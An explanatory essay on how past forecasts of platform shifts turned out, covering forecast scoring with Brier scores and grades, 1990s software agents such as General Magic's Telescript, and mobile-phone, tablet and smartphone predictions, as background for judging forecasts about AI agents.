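# Past predictions of platform shifts, how they turned out, and what they imply for AI agents

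## What a platform shift is, and how to score a forecast of one

A platform shift happens when most new products, and most of the time people spend with computers, move from one layer of technology to another. The personal computer, the web and the smartphone each caused one. Since the early 1990s, analysts, company heads and investors have forecast many more, to software agents, chatbots, voice assistants, blockchains, virtual worlds and now AI agents. The earlier forecasts can help us judge how far to trust the present ones, but only if we read them carefully, because forecasters tend to word their claims loosely and the forecasts people still quote are not a fair sample.

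### Platforms, interfaces and shifts

A platform is a layer of technology on which other firms build products and through which users reach those products. In *Mobile Computing*, the economists Bresnahan and Greenstein call it a "reconfigurable base of compatible components" and stress that platforms compete for developers, whose applications make the platform worth having. Users attract more developers, so a successful platform is hard to displace.

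Windows is the standard example. In the antitrust case against Microsoft, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's 1999 *Findings of Fact* explained that an operating system is a platform because it offers applications ready-made blocks of code for jobs such as putting text on the screen. An application that relies on one system's blocks will not generally run on another until somebody adapts it.

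The web has no owner. Bresnahan and Greenstein quote a Microsoft employee who called it "a platform that nobody controls and anybody can enhance." It also arrived in a browser running on Windows and did not need to replace Windows. On smartphones, Apple's iOS and Google's Android became the new platforms, with very different rules. Apple approves every app and takes a share of the revenue, while Google lets developers sell Android apps anywhere.

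An interface is how a person gives a computer instructions and gets results back. It can change while the platform stays the same. Microsoft's MS-DOS, released in 1981, required typed commands. When Windows first shipped in 1985, it added icons and a mouse pointer but still ran on top of MS-DOS. Forecasters often assume, without argument, that a new interface such as chatbots or voice will also be a new platform.

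In the slide deck *AI eats the world*, the technology analyst Evans (2026) argues that a platform shift comes every 10 to 15 years and that innovation, investment and company creation all move to the new platform. The definition at the head of this section also requires users' time to move, because investors and start-ups can rush into a technology that the public ignores.

The stricter test also separates a platform shift from a popular product. OpenAI reports that its chatbot ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, which makes it very popular, but Evans points out that at least 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 prompts in 2025, or under three a day. To count as the centre of a platform shift, ChatGPT would also have to be where most new products get built and most hours go.

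A growing market is also different from a platform shift. In 1999 the court expected most buyers of hand-held computers, "smart" telephones and set-top boxes to buy them in addition to a PC, not in place of one. Sales of a new device can then boom while developers keep writing for the old platform and users keep spending their time on it. Growth also doesn't protect the firms already in the market. Research in Motion's BlackBerry led in business smartphones just before the market took off, and Bresnahan and Greenstein describe it ending up as "a very small platform in a very large market."

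An AI agent is software that uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own) to carry out a task of several steps with tools, such as a browser or a payment service, rather than only answer questions. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly treats agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools for real-world tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In 1995, the researchers Wooldridge and Jennings found the question of what an agent is "embarrassing" for their field, as quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still finds no widely accepted definition and works with five components: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

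Disagreement over what counts as an agent affects scoring. If a company renames its customer-service chatbot an "agent", it counts toward a forecast of agent adoption even though the product hasn't changed. Anyone counting agents therefore needs criteria for inclusion and a date on which systems must meet them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) is a decent model. It required systems to meet every criterion for agency, at least one for impact and every one for practicality as of December 31, 2025.

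### Four claims inside one forecast

A forecast of a platform shift usually makes four claims, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. The direction is where users and developers will move. The size is how many of them will move, or what share of use or spending will shift. The date is the time by which this will happen. The form is the product, company or design through which it will happen.

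Forecasters who get the direction of a shift right can easily overlook its form. Microsoft had Windows Mobile on the market in 2000, and Google bought Android because it feared Microsoft would dominate phones as it had dominated PCs, according to Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*. Microsoft correctly expected computing to go mobile, but it also thought it could extend Windows to the phone, and touch-based devices turned out to have little in common with PCs. According to *AI eats the world* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Evans, Evans generalised the point. He argued that the first companies into a market rarely capture most of its long-term value, and that this held for PCs, browsers, search, social media and smartphones.

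Two forecasts from 2016 show how much a forecast's wording affects how it can be scored. The research firm Gartner (2016) predicted that by 2020, 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen. The same year, Microsoft promoted the slogan "bots are the new apps", referring to programs that users talk to in a chat window.

| Claim | 30% of web sessions without a screen by 2020 | "Bots are the new apps" |
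|---|---|---|
| Direction | People will browse by voice where they used to need a screen | People will reach services by conversing with programs, where they used to open apps |
| Size | 30% of browsing sessions | None |
| Date | 2020 | "In the years to come" |
| Form | Audio devices such as Google Home and Amazon's Echo | Bots inside services such as Skype and Slack, with a digital assistant calling on them |

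The Gartner forecast could be right about the direction but wrong about the size, since speakers could sell in the tens of millions and still account for a small share of web browsing. Gartner also did not define a session without a screen. A generous scorer could count asking a speaker for the weather as web browsing and a strict one could exclude it, so they could get different percentages from the same behavior.

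The slogan is vaguer still, and its wording changed as it was repeated. In the official transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), Microsoft's chief executive Nadella tells developers that "bots are like new applications," and that the change could have as profound an impact as earlier platform shifts. KSDK's press report has the punchier "Bots are the new apps." Four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) used nearly the same words and cited more than 30,000 developers building bots as a sign of progress. That figure measures supply and doesn't show whether anyone had stopped opening apps.

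The slogan is most specific about form, which forecasters have the most trouble predicting, and gives no size or date. A promise with no date can't be proven false, so an admirer could point to ChatGPT's success years later and declare the slogan vindicated. An undated denial such as "this will never catch on" is proven false if the thing catches on, but waiting can never prove it true.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

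Neither forecast came with a probability. Words are a poor substitute. In a workshop exercise described in *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, participants asked to turn "a fair chance" into a number gave answers from 15% to 75%.

The natural starting point for estimating the probability that a forecast will come true is the base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. The set of past cases counted as similar is the reference class, and different classes give different rates. For a vendor's forecast about AI agents, the class could be all published technology forecasts, only those about platform shifts, or only those in which a company predicted the success of its own product. A narrow class fits better but may contain only a few cases. No formula settles the choice, so an honest forecaster tries several classes and reports how much the rate varies.

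Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A long run of failures at 80% is evidence of poor calibration, but a single failure is not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

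Brier also proposed the score that now bears his name. In the form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives for yes-or-no events, it works like this. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the gap, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. (Brier's original added up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so his scores run from 0 to 2, exactly double.)

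On the Brier score, where lower is better, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36. The bolder forecast is better by 0.15 when the event happens and worse by 0.45 when it doesn't, so it gives a better average only if such events happen more than three times in four. If seven in ten happen, always forecasting 90% averages 0.25, which someone who knows nothing could get by always saying 50%. Always forecasting 60% averages 0.22.

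The reason is a short piece of algebra. If events of some kind happen with frequency *p*, and a forecaster gives all of them the same probability *f*, the average score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The left-hand term is a penalty for poor calibration, and it vanishes when *f* equals *p*. A forecaster who can't tell one case from another does best by stating the base rate rather than feigning certainty. The remaining term shrinks only if the forecaster can tell the cases apart. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19.

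Forecasts without probabilities can be scored in two ways. One is to read a flat "will" as 100%, so that every failure scores a full point and the Brier score is the share of forecasts that failed. That is harsh, since hardly anyone who writes "will" means certainty. The other is to infer the probability. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) took 237 predicted events from 14 documents of political forecasts and asked readers what probability the text implied for each. Separate raters, who had not seen the documents, then judged what had happened on a five-point scale from true to false. When two raters both gave a firm answer, they agreed 79% of the time. Only 187 of the 237 events received a verdict, which left about a fifth of the trained analysts' predictions unchecked, and keynote speakers' predictions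 are unlikely to be easier to check.

### Five grades

A workable record of platform forecasts therefore needs a grade for the forecasts nobody can check, and some way to credit those that were partly right. Five grades cover the ground:

- *Hit.* The change reached the stated size by the stated date, in the stated form if the forecaster gave one. "By 2020" runs to the end of 2020.
- *Late hit.* The change came as described but after the date, within twice the time the forecaster had allowed. A 2016 forecast for 2020 has until the end of 2024.
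- *Hit in another form.* The change reached the stated size, on time or within the same allowance, through a different product, company or design.
- *Miss.* The date passed and the change had not reached the stated size. A miss can still move up to a late hit, or a hit in another form, until the allowance runs out.
- *Unscorable.* The forecaster gave no size or no date and the context does not supply one, or nobody measured the thing.

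How much lateness to allow is a matter of judgement, but there has to be some limit. Otherwise a forecast that hasn't come true could never be graded a miss, because it might still come true later. The rule on size is also strict, so 25% against a forecast of 30% is a miss. It makes sense to print the actual figure beside the grade so that readers can see when a miss was close.

The same rules apply in reverse to sceptical forecasts. A prediction that a product will stay below some share until some date is a hit if it does. A prediction that it will never reach that share is a miss once it does, and can't be scored before then. The court's 1999 forecast that few consumers would give up their PCs for other devices "for the foreseeable future" falls between these two kinds, because it implies a time limit without giving a date.

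Some forecasts have clearly come true. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes one from Russell and Norvig's 1995 AI textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997. People other than the forecasters keep and publish these ratings, which leaves little room to argue about whether the forecast was right.

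The base rate depends heavily on which grades count as hits. For example, a hypothetical list of twenty forecasts might contain five hits, three late hits, two hits in another form, six misses and four unscorable forecasts. Counting only the five hits among the sixteen scorable forecasts gives 31%, while counting all three kinds of hit gives 63%. The lower figure is more useful to a reader deciding whether to build a product this year, because arriving five years early can bankrupt a company. A reader interested in where computing is heading over two decades may reasonably prefer the higher one.

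### Why famous failures mislead

Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008) collected several bad predictions from the months around the phone's launch. One editor called it "a temporary novelty." Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, saw "no chance" of it gaining significant market share and suggested Apple might get 2% or 3%. Ballmer's famous prediction is harder to grade than it seems, as Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* notes. He was talking about a share of all 1.3 billion phones sold, not just smartphones, and he never defined "significant."

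The larger problem is that Fortune picked these forecasts because they looked foolish by October 2008, so the failure rate on the list is 100%. The twelve failures might come from fifteen forecasts or from fifteen hundred, and the list would be the same. It also contains only sceptics, and anniversary articles don't cover people who rightly doubted a device that flopped, which leaves the impression that doubting a new device is a mistake.

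Lists of successes have the opposite bias. Evans's series of platform shifts runs from mainframes through PCs, the web and smartphones to generative AI. Used as a reference class, it would imply that platform shifts always arrive. Evans is well aware of this gap, and a later slide in the same deck lists some once-serious candidates that people forget, such as PointCast and VRML on the early internet and WAP on early mobile phones.

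Close study of a single case can show whether a forecast got the price, the date or the winner wrong, but not how often forecasts fail. Measuring that requires complete lists of forecasts, fixed before the outcomes were known. Gartner's screenless-browsing forecast comes from such a list, whose ten predictions also included 20% of brands abandoning their mobile apps by 2019 and a blockchain-based business worth $10 billion by 2022. Even a complete list is biased, because its publisher chose what to include, and Gartner advertised its predictions as "provocative." A success rate from such lists therefore applies to bold public claims, and is probably too low for the duller forecasts that companies make in private. Most public forecasts about AI agents are bold claims.

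## Software agents in the 1990s

In 1994 Ovum, a British market-research firm, published a report titled "Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software." Ovum apparently expected the market for agent software and products in the US and Europe to grow from an estimated $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion by 2000. Both figures come second-hand from Nwana's *Who are Investigating Software Agents for What and Why* (1996). Nwana, a researcher at British Telecommunications, computed them from numbers that Guilfoyle had published in 1995. He thought the predictions "perhaps overly optimistic", but he also warned that an information-based organisation that ignored agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri."

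Jennings and Wooldridge's *Applying Agent Technology* cited another forecast, by "one UK market researcher", possibly Ovum again, who expected the worldwide market to grow from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion by 2000. The two forecasts for 2000 are fairly close, but the starting figures differ greatly. If both described the same market, 1995 sales in only part of the world would have been almost thirteen times worldwide sales in 1994. The worldwide forecast implies that sales would roughly double every year, reaching about $75 million in 1995, less than a sixth of the other estimate.

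The most likely explanation is that the two forecasts counted different products. Jennings and Wooldridge's examples of agents ranged from the TipWizard in Microsoft Excel, which gave advice to spreadsheet users, to systems with thousands of lines of code. The technology journalist Fisher included a product that let employees look up their benefits by touch-tone phone. Fisher called the Californian company General Magic the field's "corporate pioneer", but General Magic (1996) reported revenue of $9.3 million from all its products for the first nine months of 1995, about 2% of the $476 million estimate for the full year. If the estimate was roughly right, most of the money came from products that few people now remember as agents.

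Guilfoyle's broader forecast, made in 1995, was that in ten years' time "most new IT development will be affected" and many consumer products would contain agents. It gave no market figures.

### General Magic's plan for Telescript

General Magic began in 1990 as a spin-off from Apple, where its founders had worked on the Macintosh. Its *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994) announced Telescript, a programming language for agents that would move around networks on their owners' behalf. AT&T was to run the first such network, PersonaLink, whose services would start with messaging and news, "growing rapidly" to include travel arrangements and shopping.

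*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996), by Telescript's architect, explains the technology. Computers on a network normally worked together by sending requests and replies. To delete old files from a server, a user's computer would request and receive a list of files, then send a request and receive a reply for each file it wanted to delete. Deleting fifty files took 102 messages. With Telescript, the user's computer would send the server a small program that found and deleted the files there, which took one message however many files there were. The saving mattered on slow telephone and wireless links, and the user could disconnect while the program worked.

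White saw a larger advantage in letting outside developers add software to a network. An online service such as America Online controlled what ran on its servers, so developers needed its agreement before they could offer anything new there. If the servers accepted visiting agents, a new application would need only "a buying decision on the part of an individual user." Developers could then build on the network as they built on a PC. Telescript was therefore a proposal for a new platform, which was far more ambitious than improving messaging.

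White's main example is Chris, who has to fly to Boston in two weeks:

1. Chris enters his dates, preferred airline and Visa card details into a trip-planning application on a handheld communicator.
2. The application creates an agent and gives it these details. The agent also carries an "authority", which identifies Chris as its owner, and a "permit", which can limit how long it runs, how large it grows and how much computation it uses.
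3. The agent executes an instruction called "go". The communicator packs up the running program and its data and sends them to the airline's "place", a service on a server, where the program resumes at its next instruction.
4. A second instruction, "meet", connects it to the airline's own agent, so that each program can call the other's procedures.
5. The airline's agent compares Chris's authority with the name on the Visa card, books the flight and returns a confirmation number and an itinerary.
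6. Chris's agent creates another agent to watch the return flight. It then goes back to the communicator, delivers the booking and terminates.
7. The new agent stays dormant at the airline's place, for which the airline may charge "room and board". On the day of the flight it checks the schedule every hour, and it returns to the communicator if there is a delay.

Server owners had good reason to be wary of visiting agents. In a 1994 *Economist* article excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, David Bennahum observed that an agent "looks disconcertingly like a computer virus." Telescript therefore let a place refuse agents from untrusted owners. The agent's owner, the place and the operator of the surrounding network could each set a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. The system destroyed any agent that exceeded a limit on time, size or computation, so White's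 sample code for a shopping agent reserves 10% of the agent's time and computing allowance for the return trip.

The booking required the airline to run Telescript software and write its own agent to receive Chris's. White acknowledged in 1996 that the electronic marketplace "doesn't exist yet" and called the example a scene from the future. In Spellbound Productions' *Back to the Future*, a company insider says in retrospect that the idea "wasn't theoretical", because AT&T did launch a Telescript network, PersonaLink. But the launch is weak evidence that airlines would have joined the network, and AT&T described the agents on it as performing "customized messaging tasks."

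### PersonaLink and the web

AT&T had promised PersonaLink for the summer of 1994 but did not open it nationwide until September 28. At launch, only Sony's Magic Link communicator could connect to it directly, according to the trade journal Pen-Based Computing. Motorola's Envoy came later. Both devices ran General Magic's Magic Cap operating system, which showed a drawing of an office with a telephone and a Rolodex on the desk. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*, the Envoy cost $1,500, its monthly data fees could exceed $400, and neither device was a commercial success.

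Investors and telephone companies were keener on General Magic's technology than customers were. The company's shares rose from $14 to as much as $32 on their first day of trading in 1995. General Magic (1996) announced in February that the Dutch carrier PTT Telecom had joined AT&T, NTT and France Telecom in licensing Telescript. Six weeks later, *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996) in the Los Angeles Times reported that AT&T was considering closing PersonaLink, the only commercial online service that used Telescript, which had "failed to attract much business." In July, AT&T (1996) confirmed that the service would end on August 30, after 23 months, as part of a move from proprietary networks to the Internet.

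General Magic's licensing revenue fell from $2.7 million in the third quarter of 1995 to $197,000 a year later, and in October 1996 the company said it had cut its workforce from about 280 to 200. *Calling Your Computer* (Marshall, 1997) reported that the company had lost $119 million from its founding to the end of 1996. In June 1997 its shares were at $1.38, nobody was still making either device, and a new chief executive was putting its remaining money into an assistant that users would talk to by phone.

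White had explained much of the failure before AT&T pulled out. In Pen-Based Computing's *Speaking With General Magic's Jim White* (1995), he recalled that when General Magic set out, it could only imagine a public network being built by telephone companies. Until the end of October 1995, only developers who worked for one of those companies could read how to program Telescript agents. The web had no such gatekeeper, so merchants and customers gathered there. General Magic followed them, and in June 1996 it launched a range of web products under a new name, Tabriz, which it presented as its best opportunity for growth.

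The web's success accounts for the end of PersonaLink, but agents failed to take over the web for a different reason, which White also recognized. An agent couldn't tell that the words "War and Peace" on a page were the title of a book, as a person could. Nobody could send an agent to a hundred online shops to find out which sold a product below a certain price, because every shop laid out its pages differently and for human readers. The web had grown quickly partly because publishers had to do so little, and they didn't have to provide the information that agents needed. White nonetheless remained "completely convinced" that the Internet would become agent-enabled "one way or another", with or without Telescript.

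### Two sceptical assessments

Steve Steinberg gave an early warning about intelligent agents in a 1994 "Hype List" for *Wired* magazine, quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He blamed General Magic for reviving interest in the idea, which he found "incredibly seductive" and dangerous to promote. In the 1980s, he recalled, database companies had advertised that customers could query their products in ordinary English, and this had been "the kiss of death because customers then expect too much." Few of the enthusiasts argued from a past case as Steinberg did, though one case is a very small sample.

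A more detailed verdict came in 1999 from inside the field. Nwana and Ndumu, in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, asked how much progress researchers had made since 1994 and answered that there had been little. They took an example much like White's, an agent that arranges a trip from a town near London to the American East Coast. They then listed what such an agent would have to do:

- find the relevant services, and notice when one has become unreliable
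- exchange messages with them in a common language
- agree with them on what the terms mean, since "first leg" has one meaning in travel and may have another elsewhere (the "ontology problem")
- get answers out of old airline databases that nobody designed to talk to outside programs
- plan the trip so that the taxi meets the train
- watch for strikes and bad weather, and change the plan

Researchers had made good progress on planning, but mostly with methods from before 1994. Nwana and Ndumu thought that the field had largely sidelined the ontology problem, and that hopes for agents on the open web were "rather naïve" unless it was solved. They were harsher about Telescript-style mobile agents, which they called "a solution with no clear problem" because no clear application depended on them, despite hundreds of experimental systems.

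Agents had no clear commercial success either. A year before Ovum's deadline, Nwana and Ndumu could not tell which companies were making money from agents, or which ever would. Most of the start-ups they knew were losing money, and many products on sale were "no more than meta-search engines." They admitted that colleagues might not share their views. But they had a reason to be optimistic, since they were promoting their own agent toolkit, and Nwana was retracting much of his enthusiasm from three years earlier.

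### Agents on the Semantic Web

In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, proposed with James Hendler and Ora Lassila that publishers solve the ontology problem by adding labels to their pages that programs could read. They called this the "Semantic Web". A bookseller would state in a standard format, RDF, that *War and Peace* is a book and give its price. A shared ontology would define "book" and "price" so that programs from different companies would interpret them the same way. Researchers later added a format for describing what a service does, what steps it involves and which messages a program must send to use it. An agent could then find a bookseller it had never dealt with and place an order.

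Academics took up the idea far more readily than publishers did. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, counted Google Scholar results for the phrase "software agents" in five-year periods:

| Period | Results |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 463 |
| 1995–1999 | 6,320 |
| 2000–2004 | 15,700 |
| 2005–2009 | 16,700 |
| 2010–2014 | 16,300 |
| 2015–2019 | 15,400 |
| 2020–2024 | 13,700 |

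Such counts are rough, since they include duplicates and passing mentions, but they are clear enough to show that most of the growth came after PersonaLink had closed. Research output then stayed high for two decades while hardly anyone used these agents, so research activity was a poor predictor of adoption in this case.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen attribute the failure to complicated labelling languages, industry's other priorities, and the inability of the agents of the time to process ordinary language. The logic also clashed with normal database practice. If a timetable lists no Tuesday flight, a conventional database program treats the flight as nonexistent, while a program following Semantic Web rules treats its existence as unknown. Some of the technology survived. Google and other companies use knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, and many websites add simple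 labels from a vocabulary called schema.org to help search engines. It seems that publishers will label their pages when rewarded for it, and search engines could send them visitors at a time when agents could not.

Most histories of AI omit the episode. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen examined sixteen charts of the field's booms and slumps, none of which includes software agents or the Semantic Web. A forecaster who drew a reference class from those charts would leave out the closest precedent for today's AI agents.

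### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Date | Form | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovum: $3.9 billion in the US and Europe | Little sign of it by 1999 | No agreed way to count | 2000 | Any agent product | Unscorable, probably a miss |
| Unnamed researcher: $2.6 billion worldwide | Little sign of it by 1999 | No agreed way to count | 2000 | Agent software | Unscorable, probably a miss |
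| Guilfoyle: most new IT development "affected" | Too vague to judge | "Most", but "affected" has no threshold | 2005 | Partly embedded agents | Unscorable |
| General Magic: Telescript services grow to include travel and shopping | Wrong at the time | Never attracted much business | "Rapidly" | Wrong | Miss |
| AT&T: PersonaLink opens | Not applicable | One service | Summer 1994, late by days | Right | Late hit |
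| White: the Internet becomes agent-enabled | Looks right now | None | None | Left open | Unscorable |
| Berners-Lee and colleagues: agents use a labelled web | Looks right now | None | None | Mostly wrong | Unscorable |
| Steinberg: agent branding risks disappointing customers | Right | None | None | Not applicable | Unscorable |

Ovum's forecast is the hardest to grade because it put a precise figure on a category without clear limits. Everything Nwana and Ndumu reported points to a miss, but they also found it "really difficult" to work out how much revenue was due to agents. Under a definition broad enough to include every copy of Excel with a TipWizard, the market might easily have passed $3.9 billion.

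General Magic gave no firm date either, but its forecast was still wrong. "Growing rapidly" can't reasonably mean a period longer than the life of the only commercial service that used Telescript. People later booked flights and bought books online in enormous numbers, but they did it themselves in a browser, which is not the change General Magic predicted.

White's forecast has held up much better than his product. Agents built on language models can read pages meant for people, and some now shop. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen regard these agents as "effectively realizing the Semantic Web's vision through alternative means." But White gave no date, and anyone who bought General Magic shares at $32 because they believed in the same idea had lost more than 95% of the money by the summer of 1997.

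## Mobile phones, smartphones and tablets

General Magic's handheld communicators sold poorly, but people eventually moved to pocket-sized computers. The smartphone is the clearest platform shift since the web, but forecasters mostly didn't predict its course well. In the early 1980s they greatly underestimated how many people would want a mobile phone, and in 2011 two leading research firms were wrong about which smartphone operating system would rank second only four years later.

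### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

According to a popular story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 to expect only 900,000 mobile subscribers in the US by 2000, and AT&T therefore lost interest in the business. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* repeats this story and puts the actual number at 109 million. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (So What? newsletter, 2024) instead describes the 900,000 as a worldwide forecast, and its headline refers to smartphones, which did not exist in 1980.

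The forecast is probably real, but McKinsey's part in it is doubtful. The oldest careful account seems to be *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, by the MIT economist Hausman (1997). Hausman writes that around the time of its break-up in the early 1980s, AT&T itself predicted about 1 million subscribers in 1999, but he cites no document. Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable-television company, reportedly saw the 900,000 figure in an AT&T document in 1981. McKinsey may have done the work behind AT&T's number, but the evidence supports only an AT&T forecast of roughly 1 million subscribers around the turn of the century.

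The United States passed 1 million mobile subscribers within four years of the first commercial service in 1983, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless News. Anderson (1995), in *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry*, gave Congress the official counts: 340,000 subscribers in 1985, 5.3 million by 1990 and over 25 million by February 1995. The White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* put the number at 86 million at the end of 1999. AT&T's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about 86. It counts as a miss even though subscribers did reach 1 million by that date, because AT&T was estimating the total, not a minimum.

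Like AT&T, many early forecasters underestimated demand. They assumed that 1% or 2% of people would subscribe, as RCR Wireless News recalled, and expected fewer than 1 million subscribers in 1990. RCR Wireless News' *Cellular licenses* adds that the industry once expected cellular service to be viable only in the 40 largest US markets. Hausman found demand "considerably greater than any forecasts that I have seen" from either cellular companies or equipment makers. In 1993, on the industry's tenth anniversary, forecasters joked about the old predictions while making new ones that were just as badly low.

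By 1995 some forecasters had begun to expect rapid growth. The National Academies' *The Unpredictable Certainty* (1997) records that a trade association surveyed its members and forecast almost 118 million US subscriptions by 2000. That total included pagers, so it isn't directly comparable with the number of phones, but phones alone came close to it. Customers also misjudged their own future behaviour. Gallup's *Misjudging Cellphone Adoption* reports that in early 2000, 23% of US adults said they would never get a mobile phone.

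AT&T regarded cellular as a better telephone service for moving vehicles, according to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025). This is one reason for the low forecasts. Most cellular phones were car phones until the mid-1990s. Consistent with this, Hausman found that across the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993, a place with 10% longer commutes had about 10% more subscribers, other things equal.

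The same analysis shows why the car phone was a poor guide. A 10% price cut raised the number of subscribers by only about 5%. But with price, income, population and commuting time held constant, demand more than tripled in those four years. Hausman's model doesn't identify the cause, which could be better coverage, smaller handsets or seeing other people with a phone. A forecaster who predicted every price cut correctly but assumed that people's interest would stay the same would still have greatly underestimated demand.

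AT&T's forecast for mobile phones was far too low, but McCaw still made use of it. He noticed that cellular licences were cheap, at $4.50 per resident of the area they covered, so he bought as many as he could and borrowed against AT&T's projections to buy more. By late 1992 his company had two million subscribers, about twice what AT&T had once expected for the entire country in 1999. AT&T bought the company in 1994 for $11.5 billion.

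### Gates on tablets, Ballmer on the iPhone

In November 2001 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, showed prototypes of the Tablet PC at the Comdex trade fair and predicted that within five years it would be "the most popular form of PC sold in America." Microsoft's *Gates Showcases Tablet PC, Xbox at COMDEX* (2001) describes the Tablet PC as a full computer the size of a legal notepad, half the weight of most laptops, with a pen and Windows XP. Acer, Compaq, Fujitsu and Toshiba had built prototypes, and Gates was already using a Tablet PC as his everyday computer.

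The next day, Michael Dell, whose company sold PCs, questioned whether anyone wanted such a tablet, according to eWeek's *Dell Questions Tablet Demand* (2001). He was right about Windows tablets, which "never captured consumers' attention," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Does Microsoft have an iPad-killing tablet in the works?* (2010). Apple's iPad, however, sold in the millions within months of its launch in 2010.

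The iPad makes it tempting to give Gates credit for a hit in another form. But he had predicted that tablets would outsell every other kind of PC, and the allowance for lateness ran out in November 2011. The iPad would have had to overtake laptops in America less than two years after going on sale, and it was not a PC in Gates's sense anyway. The grade is a miss. Gates correctly saw that people would want a computer they could use away from a desk, and he assumed, as Microsoft did with phones, that it would run Windows. (In the same speech he predicted that three-quarters of American homes would have a PC by 2010, up from just over half. People who collect bad predictions don't quote that one.)

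Steve Ballmer made his remark about the iPhone in April 2007, two months before the launch, in an on-stage interview with David Lieberman of *USA Today*. He was thinking about price, and called the iPhone "a $500 subsidized item." MacRumors' *Ballmer on iPhone Marketshare* (2007) pointed out that Ballmer was only assuming the price included a subsidy from the phone company. Gruber (2007) listed the launch prices as $499 and $599. A year later, American buyers could get a newer model for $199 with a two-year contract.

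Ballmer's forecast was wrong. "Significant" was vague, but he also gave numbers that can be checked. His 2% or 3% of all phones sold came to at most 39 million a year. Gartner (2015) counted 60 million iPhones sold in the first three months of 2015 alone. Even if annual phone sales had doubled since 2007, that would be about 9% of the market.

Other sceptics had different reasons. Jim Balsillie, co-chief executive of BlackBerry's maker, called the iPhone "one more entrant into an already very busy space", according to Fortune (2017), and thought it would be an overstatement to call it a sea-change for BlackBerry. The journalist David Haskin, in Fortune's earlier collection, expected unspectacular sales after an initial frenzy and thought the iPhone might become "Apple's next Newton", a reference to Apple's failed handheld of the 1990s.

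Haskin's mistake is the most instructive, because comparing a new device with an earlier one is a sensible way to start a forecast. He had only one case, the Newton, though General Magic's communicators would have given him a second. But the Newton was an extra device to carry, while the iPhone replaced something people already carried. An investment recommendation from the same period, quoted in Fortune, made nearly this point when it described the iPhone as a phone and an iPod in one that would attract people besides ordinary phone buyers.

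### Windows Phone in second place

Early in 2011 Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, agreed to replace Symbian, its own smartphone operating system, with Microsoft's Windows Phone. Within weeks the research firms IDC and Gartner forecast that Windows Phone would overtake the iPhone's iOS and rank second to Google's Android by 2015. The table compares their forecasts with Gartner's count of sales for the first quarter of 2015.

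| Operating system | Gartner's 2011 forecast for 2015 | IDC's 2011 forecasts for 2015 | Actual share, first quarter of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 48.8% | 43–45% | about 79% |
| Windows Phone | 19.5% | over 20% | about 2.5% |
| iOS | 17.2% | about 15% | 17.9% |

One quarter is not a full year, but the gap is too large for that to matter. Windows Phone reached about an eighth of the predicted share, and Microsoft had given up on phones by the end of 2019, the deadline for counting a late hit, so both forecasts are misses. Gartner was very nearly right about Apple, and both firms correctly named Android as the leader but misjudged the size of its lead.

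The figures suggest that Gartner and IDC both assumed Nokia's existing customers would move to Microsoft. Gartner expected Symbian to fall from 19.2% of the market in 2011 to almost nothing in 2015, according to Mackie (2011), in *Gartner*, and gave Microsoft 19.5%. IDC had Symbian at 20.9% in 2011, as Weintraub (2011), in *IDC*, reported, and gave Microsoft a little over 20% in 2015. Pocket Gamer's *Android and Windows Phone 7 to lead market* confirms that Gartner had revised its forecast because of the Nokia deal, reasoning that Nokia's lower prices would bring in buyers whom Microsoft couldn't reach alone.

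This would have made sense if people chose phones mainly by brand. But a Symbian owner who moved to Windows Phone had to learn a new system and find new apps, which was no easier than moving to Android, and Windows Phone had fewer apps. Gartner's own explanation in 2015 was a "weak ecosystem and a less desirable mobile brand." Timing also hurt Windows Phone, as the first Windows Phone 7 handsets arrived only in late 2010. A press report quoted in MacDailyNews' *The rise and fall of Windows Mobile under outgoing CEO Steve Ballmer* (2013) argued that iOS and Android had by then left little room for a third system, and put Windows Phone at 3.7% of smartphones in 2013.

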